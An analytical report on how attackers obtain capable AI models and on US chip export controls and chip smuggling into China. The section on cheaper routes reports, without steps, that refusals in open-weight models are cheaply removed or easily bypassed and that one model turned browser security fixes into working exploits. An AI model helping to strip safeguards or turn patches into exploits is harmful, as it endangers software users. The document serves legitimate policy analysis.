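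State-backed firms elsewhere have already trained large models. Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP includes Metabrain, which belongs to Aramco, the Saudi state oil company. The estimate for Metabrain is 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but it is imprecise. Aramco is outside the AI industry, in a country with no leading AI developer, and it was still able to assemble the chips and the people, though nothing suggests that it built the model to do harm.

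Many smaller states could raise the few hundred million dollars needed for a 10²⁵ FLOP project, about the price of a handful of fighter aircraft. A 10²⁶ FLOP project would cost billions, which only the richer of these states could justify. For most smaller states, the harder part would be recruiting researchers who have trained such large models before and finding a chip supplier.

It is doubtful whether criminal groups could pay for a frontier training run or would choose to. The richest might have $21 million for the final run, but few could also pay for the experiments and a research team. They would have to buy thousands of chips, or sign a long lease for them, without attracting attention. They also expect a return on their money, so they would have to earn much more with a custom model than with a free one. Terrorist groups have the same difficulties and usually less money. These are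 rough judgements because both kinds of group keep their finances secret.

There appears to be no public record of a criminal or terrorist group training its own large model. This is weak evidence about secret state programmes, which could be hard to distinguish from ordinary commercial or military development.

In the known cases, attackers used models others had built. *Beyond the Binary*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), mentions allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited. If the allegations are true, people working for a state that can afford to train its own models still found it easier to download a foreign one.

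### Cheaper ways to get a capable model

**Misusing an account.** An account gives an attacker the best public models at the price everyone else pays. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives a rough idea of that price. The institute had models attack a simulated corporate network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. One long attempt with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost roughly $85.

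The provider can defend against misuse with refusals, classifiers and monitoring, and can close the attacker's account. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* recounts that in late 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which the attackers had used Claude to automate 80 to 90 per cent of their operations. Anthropic could notice the campaign because the requests went through its own service, but the campaign was already under way by the time it could act.

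An attacker can download an open-weight model for free and remove its refusals for as little as tens of dollars. After that, the attacker pays only to run the model. At advertised prices, the same attempt on AISI's network would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although neither got as far as Opus 4.6.

Only defences built into a model can accompany its weights, and at present they do little. AISI reports that safeguards hardly hindered its tests, and its researchers easily got past the few refusals from DeepSeek's model without altering the weights. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that GLM-5.2 would help develop cyber exploits and refused fewer sensitive biology questions than the American comparison models, though GLM-5.2 seemed harder to jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models. Moonshot's later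 Kimi K3 also helped with offensive cyber operations without objection, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

**Distilling a closed model.** The cost depends on how much of the original model's ability the attacker wants. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens of DeepSeek-R1's answers are enough to transfer much of its reasoning to another model. In early 2026, SemiAnalysis was paying around $5 per million tokens for its own AI use. At that price, 4 billion tokens would cost $20,000. Training an existing model of 32 billion weights on those tokens would take about 540 H100-hours, or $1,600.

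Distilled models can do impressively well on narrow tests. A 32-billion-weight model distilled from R1 scored 94.3 per cent on a mathematics benchmark, against 97.3 per cent for R1 itself. The gap was wider on difficult science questions, at 62.1 against 71.5 per cent. A version with 1.5 billion weights scored only 33.8 per cent on the science questions, so an attacker cannot shrink a model very far without losing much of its usefulness.

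Copying a frontier model's full range of abilities takes far more compute. Epoch AI guesses from patchy evidence that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold, but probably not tenfold. If so, the attack-cost ratio for broad distillation, counting only compute, is between 0.1 and 1, and an attacker copying a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train would still need at least 10²⁵. Distilled models may also do well on popular benchmarks but less well elsewhere. A model that has to reason in many settings probably needs its own large-scale reinforcement learning, which another model's answers cannot fully replace.

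Providers can watch for accounts that collect answers in bulk, or offer their best models only to selected customers. Monitoring has not prevented large attempts. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude, and attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax alone. Epoch AI thinks those exchanges could have yielded 100 billion tokens. Fast Company Middle East reported in April 2026 that Google had a similar complaint about someone who allegedly sent Gemini over 100,000 prompts.

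Someone who steals a model's weights gets the complete model and the benefit of all the experiments that preceded the final training run. Theft can also provide a model that its developer has never released, which nobody outside the developer can distil.

There is no reliable public figure for the cost of stealing a frontier model's weights. The cost depends on the developer's security, and a state would mostly use intelligence officers and tools it already has. No such theft had been publicly confirmed by the end of 2025, but that is weak reassurance because a careful thief would leave no evidence. Only weight security can prevent the theft. A thief would still need chips to run the model, and the stolen weights would give little help in building its successor.

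| Route | Rough cost | What the attacker gets | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misusing an account | Under $100 for a long task | The best public models, until the provider closes the account | Refusals, classifiers and monitoring |
| Modifying an open-weight model | Tens of dollars, plus running costs | A permanent copy of a model some months behind the frontier | Tamper-resistant safeguards |
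| Distilling a narrow ability | About $20,000 | A smaller model that is good at some tasks | Account monitoring and restricted access |
| Stealing weights | Unknown | The complete model, possibly an unreleased one | Weight security |
| Training with 10²⁵ FLOP | $21 million for the final run, perhaps $130 million to $420 million in all | A model without anyone else's safeguards | Compute governance |

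### How far open-weight models are behind

Modifying an open-weight model is the cheapest of these routes for sustained use, so whether an attacker needs another route depends largely on how far open-weight models lag behind the leading closed models. Analysts express this gap as the time since a closed model first reached the open-weight model's level.

Most estimates of the gap to the frontier in 2026 fall between four and eight months. From January to May, the gap averaged four months on Epoch AI's capabilities index. In April, CAISI placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. It later found GLM-5.2, released in June, similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, released the previous December.

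In July, AISI measured a gap of four to seven months in cyber capabilities, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI compared Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 with closed models and found a gap of six to seven months (*Open-weight models*). The tests were different, so the figures do not show that the gap grew between July and October.

UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that a joint test in July found Kimi K3 significantly weaker on cyber tasks than the newest frontier models. Some observers nevertheless think the gap has all but closed. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) noted the same month that Kimi K3 had overtaken Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship model until June, in the evaluation site Arena's ranking of text models. The cyber test is more relevant to an attacker planning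 a cyber operation.

Estimates of how far open models lag also depend on whether developers could have seen the test. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the gap at four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones. One likely reason is that developers of open-weight models tune them to the public tests, in which case the shorter figures understate the gap.

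The gap also changes over time. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* argues that it moves in cycles, in which a leading company makes an advance and pulls ahead, then others work out how it was done and catch up. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight developers will soon match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026 that made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had seen.

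### When training from scratch makes sense

An attacker has reason to train a model only if it would be enough better than the best one they could otherwise get to justify the extra cost. For most attackers, it would not be. Experienced teams trained the leading open-weight models of late 2025 with less than 10²⁵ FLOP each. A newcomer could spend $21 million on a final run, and several times that on preparations, and end up with a model worse than one they could download for free.

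Even a newcomer able to match the best closed model would gain only a temporary lead. Suppose the training run takes three months and open-weight models reach the same level four to eight months after the closed one. It would then lead anyone who waited by one to five months. The final run alone would cost $207 million or more if it takes 10²⁶ FLOP. A state preparing for a particular conflict might pay that. A criminal group could instead use the model it already has and download the next one.

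An attacker has more reason to train a model if waiting for a public release would not provide a suitable one. Developers might keep a dangerous capability out of every public model by filtering the training data or by not releasing their strongest systems. If the attacker also cannot steal a model with that capability, training one becomes the only way to get it. Better safeguards would make this situation more common.

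Independence is another reason. Users of an open-weight model already have some independence, since nobody can withdraw their copy, but they cannot make the developer release the next model. Epoch AI notes that Alibaba has shown signs of moving to closed releases and that Meta has repeatedly changed its position. A government that wants advanced AI for its armed forces or intelligence services over many years may not want to rely on the business plans of foreign companies. It may also worry that a foreign model contains hidden flaws, or that a foreign provider would see its requests.

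Some states hardly need to decide whether to pay for a frontier training run. American and Chinese companies already train large models to sell, and if a government can get those companies' help, it can have a capable model for little more than the cost of adapting one. The price of a training run doesn't deter such a government from misuse, because customers and investors have already paid it.

Compute governance aimed at attackers who train their own models therefore mostly concerns states and the companies they can direct. It would stop only attackers who have hundreds of millions of dollars, a capable team, and a need that no available model meets.

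### Attackers whom neither defence reaches

Neither kind of defence reaches an attacker for whom an open-weight model is good enough. No provider can close the attacker's account, current safeguards can be removed cheaply, and running one copy takes too few chips for an export control or a reporting rule to catch. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed frontier models reportedly did not cover open-weight ones (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*).

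Such attackers can already do real damage. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. It did this for six releases at roughly $1,000 each, so a criminal with that budget does not need a training cluster.

Compute governance can affect this group only indirectly, by delaying the next open-weight model. In November 2026, EconoTimes reported that US limits on advanced computing could delay releases from Z.ai and Moonshot. A delay would give software companies and their users more time to fix weaknesses before more capable models became freely available. It would not affect GLM-5.3, because anyone who has downloaded that model can keep it.

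## How do chip export controls restrict who can train?

The United States requires a licence to send powerful AI chips to China and some other countries. Since November 2026, it has also required one for chips in overseas data centres that rent out large amounts of compute to companies from China and other countries under a US arms embargo. These controls make it harder for those companies to train large models. But the licence requirement depends mainly on where a company is headquartered, and hardly at all on whether it intends harm.

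### Who makes AI chips

Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design AI chips but do not manufacture them. They send the designs to a foundry, usually TSMC, which prints the circuits on silicon wafers and cuts the wafers into small pieces called dies. The foundry or a packaging company then joins the processor dies to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the processor busy. Micron, Samsung and SK Hynix are the main makers of this memory outside China.

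Foundries and memory makers depend on a similarly small group of equipment suppliers. ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, and many of the other critical tools come from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan.

A government can restrict exports of finished chips, the memory that goes into them, or the machines that make both. The United States restricts exports of all three. If it restricted only finished chips, a country denied them could buy the machines and make its own. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), a report by the Washington think tank IFP, credits the limits on machines with keeping China's output of AI chips to a small fraction of the American total.

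### How US law covers chips made abroad

The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to chips that never enter the United States, such as those shipped straight from a factory in Taiwan to a data centre in Malaysia. The rule covers an item made abroad if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. Since advanced foundries rely on American tools and design software, the rule covers practically all leading AI chips. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control office of the US Commerce Department, added more rules of this type in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024).

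The controls still apply to a chip after its first sale. A company may need a licence to export it from the United States, to send it from one foreign country to another, or to transfer it to a new user or use within a foreign country. The US Bureau of Industry and Security can put a foreign company that breaks the rules on its Entity List, and suppliers then need a licence to sell that company American technology. The threat of being listed deters companies because few chip companies or data centres can do without American technology.

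### Which chips need a licence

The main measure of a chip's power in these rules is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses to represent each number. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. With 8-bit numbers it performs twice as many operations a second, but the bit length is halved, so the TPP stays the same.

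Since October 2023, exporting a data-centre chip to China has required a US licence if the chip's total processing performance (TPP) is 4,800 or more. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 can also need one if it has high performance per square millimetre of silicon. Without that second test, a company could buy many small, fast chips and link them together.

Limiting the performance of each chip does not limit a developer's total computing power. In 2025, Nvidia was reportedly planning a chip for China called the B30A, with half the performance of its best chip, the B300, at about half the price. A developer could have made up the difference by buying twice as many, and IFP estimated that the training cluster would cost only about 20 per cent more than one built with B300s. A limit on chip performance hinders training only if it is low enough to make a large cluster impractical, or if officials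 also limit the number of chips.

### How the rules developed

The first broad controls, issued on 7 October 2022, covered chips that were both very fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which it sold legally in China because the chip's slower connections kept it outside the controls. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the condition about connections and instead used total processing performance (TPP) and performance density, which brought the H800 under control. Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP of about 2,400, to stay within the new limits.

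In January 2025, the departing Biden administration issued a much broader regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule, published as BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It would have required licences to export advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions for close allies, and limited how many chips most other countries could import. The rule also introduced a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. After protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

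In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 chip to China, but in July it said it would grant such licences. By October, according to IFP, officials had approved only limited quantities. By then Chinese regulators had banned purchases of the H20 and another of Nvidia's reduced-performance chips, apparently to help Chinese chipmakers or to gain leverage in trade talks.

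Until January 2026, US officials reviewed applications to export chips such as Nvidia's H200 with a presumption of denial. BIS then switched to case-by-case review for chips up to a certain performance, which made it easier to sell faster chips. The H200 has more than six times the TPP of the H20 and is about as fast as an H100.

The conditions for these sales (Federal Register, 2026) show some of what officials check in a licence application. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what its maker ships to customers in the United States, and production for China may not divert capacity from American orders. The recipient must check its own customers so that no prohibited party uses the chips remotely. An independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States. Officials also check that no rule bars the particular buyer or use.

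Some of these conditions protect American customers' supply of chips. Others are meant to keep chips from users whom officials identify through existing lists and restrictions. The applicant does not have to show that the models it trains will be safe or that it will prevent others from misusing them.

A licence does not guarantee a sale, since the Chinese government can discourage or forbid the purchase. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported on 9 November 2026 that China was running short of Nvidia chips, both those it could buy legally and those it could rent abroad. A week later, John Moolenaar, chair of the House of Representatives committee on China, said America's most advanced AI chips were "simply not for sale" there (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). Chips above the H20 are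 therefore no longer ruled out altogether, but Chinese companies cannot count on getting as many as they want.

### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could rent chips that it was not allowed to buy. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, traces this to a 2009 opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, in which BIS held that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity over a network. A data centre in Malaysia could import Nvidia chips and rent them to a customer in Beijing, because no chip went to China.

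BIS issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) as an interim final rule, so it took effect on 19 November 2026, before the public had commented. Comments are open until 19 January 2027. According to a BIS press release (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. It came days after the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, drew attention to Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips.

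The rule restricts renting by controlling the chips in the data centre, without declaring renting to be an export. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or a country in Group D:5. Group D:5 consists of countries under a US arms embargo. There are more than 20, including China, Iran and North Korea (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a supplier cannot avoid the requirement by ignoring warning signs.

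A data centre can also come under the rule after it has received its chips, if it starts renting more than the permitted amount to these companies. Its owner or operator must then apply for a licence. A data centre that was already exceeding that amount has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one, or it may "face future export restrictions". That threat is serious for a company that plans to buy the next generation of chips, but weaker for one that can manage with the chips it has, because BIS cannot switch off chips that are already in Malaysia.

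Officials will consider these applications case by case. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products and posts people see on shopping sites and social media, because BIS considers them less of a threat. The same chips can train a language model, so a supplier or data centre relying on the exemption must know what its customer is running.

### What the 12,000,000 TPP threshold allows

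At about 15,800 TPP per H100, the threshold is equal to some 760 chips:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

The table shows how long 760 H100s would take to complete jobs of different sizes at 40 per cent utilisation and ordinary 16-bit speed.

| Job | Compute | Time on 760 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Undoing a safeguard with an attack-cost ratio of 1% on a 10²⁶ FLOP model | 10²⁴ FLOP | 5½ weeks |
| Final training run of Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 7 months |
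| Larger training run | 10²⁵ FLOP | Just over a year |
| Run at the scale of recent frontier models | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10½ years |

The threshold would therefore keep a Chinese company without a licence from renting enough chips in one overseas data centre to train a frontier model in a useful time. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would be possible but slow. Open-weight models follow the frontier by about four to eight months, so a model that took a year to train might be out of date by the time it was finished.

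A company could still train a model like Kimi K2.5 in seven months, or in under four if it used 8-bit numbers at the same utilisation. The 10²⁵ FLOP run would take a little over six months with 8-bit numbers. An H100 performs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, but its TPP is the same for both. The threshold allows fewer of the newer chips, only about 200 B300s going by IFP's comparison of the B30A with the H100.

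Splitting the work between data centres may not get round the limit. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the rule adds together "linked" data centres, meaning those that share resources and balance work as a single system. Sites that share a training run would probably count as linked. But a developer could use one site for experiments, another to generate training data and a third to run a finished model, without linking them.

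The threshold also does little against attackers who start from somebody else's model. Even an attack needing 1 per cent of a frontier model's training compute would take 760 H100s less than six weeks, and removing present safeguards takes far less compute than that. The threshold does not prevent a company from running a capable model either, since 760 H100s can run many copies at once. BIS says it wants to prevent access to enough compute for "training or running" advanced models, but its threshold limits training much more tightly than running.

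### The rest of the November rule

The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. BIS considers these countries more likely than most to let chips pass to prohibited users. Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt from this requirement if the exporter files the necessary reports. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly. An American cloud company can thus expand in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian one, but it must still comply with the separate limit on renting to companies from embargoed countries.

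The Commerce Department can add other countries to the five. It also threatens governments that tolerate evasion with consequences, including import restrictions on their goods, which gives those governments a reason to watch data centres that BIS would have trouble inspecting itself.

A Chinese company that cannot buy Nvidia's chips might design its own and order them from a foreign foundry, perhaps through a front company. Since January 2025, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) has required foundries and packaging companies to presume that an advanced chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless they can establish otherwise. The November rule also gives them fewer ways to overcome that presumption when the designer or its parent is in a country to which AI chip exports need a licence.

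Finally, the rule formally removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on exporting the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP. Since the government never enforced that control, removing it changes little in practice. Even if enforced, it would have required developers to get a licence before sending weights abroad, which would not have stopped thieves. The remaining rules cover chips and leave weight security to developers.

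It is too early to know how much the November rule will restrict training. *SemiAnalysis* (2026), AIAIAI.FYI's summary of the research firm's analysis, reports that customers or suppliers delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of AI cloud business after the rule came out. Chinese developers may now move training to China and keep running their models abroad. If so, they would have to train on the scarcer chips inside China, but foreign cloud companies would no longer be able to see that training.

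### Do the controls fit the threat of misuse?

BIS justifies the rule partly by the risk of misuse, saying that advanced AI could help foreign armed forces and intelligence services develop weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks and spread disinformation. Its 2022 and 2023 controls had a more directly military purpose, which BIS described as stopping China from buying or making chips "critical for military advantage". Moolenaar welcomed the November rule partly because it would protect America's lead in the AI race, which is a different aim from preventing attacks.

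Whether a company needs a licence, however, depends on location and ownership. A Chinese company needs permission to obtain 1,000 H100s abroad to train a medical model, while a French or Japanese company can generally obtain 30,000 for any purpose without it. A company using chips inside the United States needs no export licence because the chips are not being exported. Officials added Malaysia and Brazil to the list because chips might pass through them to China, and did not claim that developers there were more likely to misuse AI.

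Relying on headquarters is practical because officials can check who owns a company, although owners sometimes hide behind front companies. Intentions are much harder to check, because a model for finding and fixing software flaws takes much the same training as one for exploiting them, and a buyer's plans can change after the chips arrive.

Sorting buyers by country is also less crude for frontier training than it would be for ordinary crime, because the attackers with the money and motive to train their own model are mostly states and companies that states can direct. The controls work best against states with no chip industry and few chips. If North Korea or Iran can't import thousands of advanced chips or rent them abroad, it can't complete a large training run, however much it is willing to pay.

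China is different because it already has many chips and makes more. IFP judges export policy by the ratio of American to Chinese computing power. It estimated that the United States would gain 31 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026 with no exports and no smuggling, but less than four times as much if it approved the B30A for export. The ratio matters in a military or commercial rivalry because a country with more chips can train more models and use them more widely.

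For misuse, the absolute number of chips matters more, because one dangerous model may be enough. The 31-fold scenario still assumes that China would produce the equivalent of 167,000 B300s in 2026. Even if each were worth only two H100s, that would be 334,000 H100-equivalents, about 11 times the number needed to finish a 10²⁶ FLOP run in three months. IFP warns that estimates of Chinese production rest largely on models of factory capacity, but actual production would have to be less than a tenth of this estimate before a determined government lacked the chips for one such run. Export controls can make China choose between projects and make each one slower and more expensive, but they can't be relied on to stop its highest-priority project.

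### Objections from industry and China

Nvidia lobbied for permission to sell better chips to China. Supporters of such sales argue that restrictions leave the Chinese market to Huawei, which can use the income to become a stronger competitor. IFP replies that Huawei was already selling nearly everything it could make, and that China would favour its own suppliers whether or not Nvidia was allowed to compete. This reply is convincing while Huawei lacks manufacturing capacity, but would be weaker if Huawei overcame that shortage.

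Cloud companies worry about having to establish who ultimately owns each customer and add up what they provide across linked sites. Morrison Foerster advises the industry to consider commenting on the threshold and on how BIS counts towards it. The firm also calls some of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier rentals contestable. A company that relied on BIS's old position could reasonably fear punishment for business it believed was lawful.

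The Chinese government rejects the controls. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesperson called the November rule "typical economic coercion" and an example of long-arm jurisdiction. China's commerce ministry said that the United States was stretching the idea of national security and interfering in trade between China and other countries, and it promised countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

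The complaint about jurisdiction describes the rules accurately, since they depend on American authority over dealings between foreign companies. The charge that security is only a pretext is less convincing, because the November rule exempts recommender systems, which are commercially valuable to Chinese companies. But the conditions that favour American chip buyers and Moolenaar's remarks about the AI race give the Chinese government reason to think the United States also wants an economic advantage. That makes it harder to present the controls as a shared defence against misuse, though China would also have reason to want such a defence.

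## How much controlled compute still gets through, and can chips be tracked?

By the end of 2025, smugglers had probably moved several hundred thousand H100-equivalents into China. Chinese developers were also renting chips abroad and buying Huawei chips. The time a chip takes to answer a signal can show roughly where it is, which would help officials find missing chips. As of early December 2026, however, no American law required exporters to check where their chips were.

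### Estimating the amount of smuggling

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents of compute had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of the compute in China and 3 per cent of the world's, or roughly as much as xAI had at the time. The estimate covers only chips that physically entered the country, so it leaves out compute that Chinese companies rent elsewhere.

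Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so Epoch AI built two models to estimate how many there are. The diversion model starts from chips that left legitimate supply chains, and the resale model starts from the trade in restricted chips inside China. Nearly every smuggled chip is both diverted and resold, so the two models should give about the same total.

For the diversion model, Epoch AI added up the cases that prosecutors and journalists had alleged in 2024 and 2025, and got about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up nine tenths of this. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers, or about 141,000 H100-equivalents. The other involves about 111,000 H100-equivalents that Megaspeed, the Singapore data-centre company, imported but Nvidia did not find at the company's sites.

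Epoch AI then reduces the total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. The Supermicro indictment, for example, explicitly places only $510 million of the servers in China, although other passages suggest that at least half of the full amount arrived.

The largest adjustment is for smuggling that nobody has detected. Epoch AI assumes that the known cases represent between 10 and 80 per cent of the total, with a median of 25 per cent. It bases this partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The relationship is simple:

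smuggled total = quantity in known cases ÷ detection rate

If 150,000 H100-equivalents from the known cases reached China, the total reaching China would be about 190,000 at a detection rate of 80 per cent, 600,000 at 25 per cent and 1.5 million at 10 per cent. The full diversion model produces similar figures, with a median of 530,000 and an interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from the detection rate, which nobody has measured.

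The resale model multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 dealers, most of them selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It adds an allowance for buyers who don't use dealers. This gives a median estimate of 700,000 H100-equivalents and an even wider interval, from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch AI combines the models by repeatedly drawing a value from each and taking a weighted average that favours the diversion model. Both models allow a small chance of very high totals, which pulls up the median of these averages, so the combined figure of 660,000 is nearer to the higher of the two models' medians. Averaging also narrows the interval, which is reasonable only if the two models' errors are largely independent. They may not be, because both models use some of the same press reports.

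### Do other estimates agree?

Two earlier estimates are lower but well within Epoch AI's range. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gives a median estimate of 140,000 chips for 2024 alone. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, extends that estimate through 2025. The table shows all three estimates in H100-equivalents, following Epoch AI's comparison.

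| | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | Starts from CNAS | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The estimates differ more on which chips smugglers moved than on how many. Epoch AI thinks roughly half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, and one Blackwell B200 does the work of about two and a half H100s.

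The agreement between these estimates is less reassuring because they are not fully independent. ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method for its resale model. All three also depend on what journalists and prosecutors happened to find, so a single discovery can change the result. ChinaTalk's estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 when the Supermicro case became public.

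Trade statistics provide a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, calls this gap consistent with smuggling. If the missing $3.2 billion of servers held as many chips per dollar as those in the Supermicro case, they would contain the equivalent of about 180,000 H100s.

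Two countries' trade records can also disagree for innocent reasons, such as different ways of treating goods in transit, and not every server contains AI chips. But the gap covers only one route into China, so if even half of it is smuggling, a total in the low hundreds of thousands is easy to believe. The trade figures don't help much in judging the upper end of the range.

A more recent claim would put the total near that upper end. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China, based on SemiAnalysis data. That is enough power for 1.2 million H100s at about 1.25 kilowatts each, the rate for the 20,000-chip cluster that Sastry and colleagues described, and newer chips do more work per watt. But the claim dates from December 2026, so it may include nearly a year of smuggling that Epoch AI's estimate does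 not.

The cases researchers can document from public records are tiny by comparison. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that investigates illicit networks, found 56 restricted chips in Chinese universities' purchases over about six months. In trade data from 2023 to 2025, it found 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million. It thinks these figures almost certainly understate the problem.

Seizures are small too. Associated Press' *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes a case from October. The shipment held about 700 H100-equivalents by the Supermicro conversion, or 0.1 per cent of Epoch AI's median.

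### What could the smuggled chips train?

If one developer had all 660,000 H100-equivalents in a single data centre and ran them for 100 days at 40 per cent utilisation, they would deliver:

660,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP

This is more than four times the size of Grok 4's training run. Even the bottom of Epoch AI's range, 290,000, would be enough for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP.

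No developer in China is likely to get close to that from smuggled chips. The chips in a large training run constantly exchange results, so they need to be close together and connected by fast links. Smuggled chips have gone to many buyers, often in small lots. One dealer described typical orders of 200 or 300 chips, and an order for 2,400 H100s was large enough to make the news. The buyers also compete with one another, and they need many of their chips to run models for customers or to test ideas.

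ChinaTalk adds that Nvidia would not repair a large cluster of smuggled chips, although other engineers might be able to. If a single developer gathered a tenth of the smuggled compute, about 66,000 H100-equivalents, it could complete a frontier-scale run of about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. But that quantity is far larger than any order journalists have reported.

The order of 2,400 H100s would have been enough to complete the final training run of Kimi K2.5, at 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, in about ten weeks. Enforcement that breaks up large smuggling operations can therefore make frontier runs harder while doing little to prevent smaller runs of that size. To prevent those, officials would have to stop nearly every large order.

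### Rented chips and chips made in China

Smuggling is one of four ways Chinese developers get compute. ChinaTalk estimated each separately, for a total of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. A colleague's estimate, based on the compute needed to train and run Chinese models, was nearly the same.

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% interval | Share of total |
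|---|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million | 36% |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | 32% |
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | 16% |

Renting, the largest source, was generally legal until the November 2026 rule. It is the hardest source to estimate, because cloud companies do not publish how much of their capacity goes to Chinese customers. Much of the rented compute was in new data centres in Southeast Asia, which had better chips than Chinese companies could legally buy.

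ChinaTalk doubts that developers could use this capacity for large training runs, because signals take time to travel between China and the data centres. A reader objected that this delay should not matter, and that seems right. The chips in a training run need fast connections to one another, but a developer in Beijing only has to send data and instructions and collect the results. The reader thought Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad would be a bigger obstacle.

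If so, rented clusters were probably more useful for frontier training than smuggled chips, because they already had thousands of advanced chips connected in one place. The new rule restricts these clusters, so it could affect training more than a crackdown on smuggling would, if officials can identify the customers.

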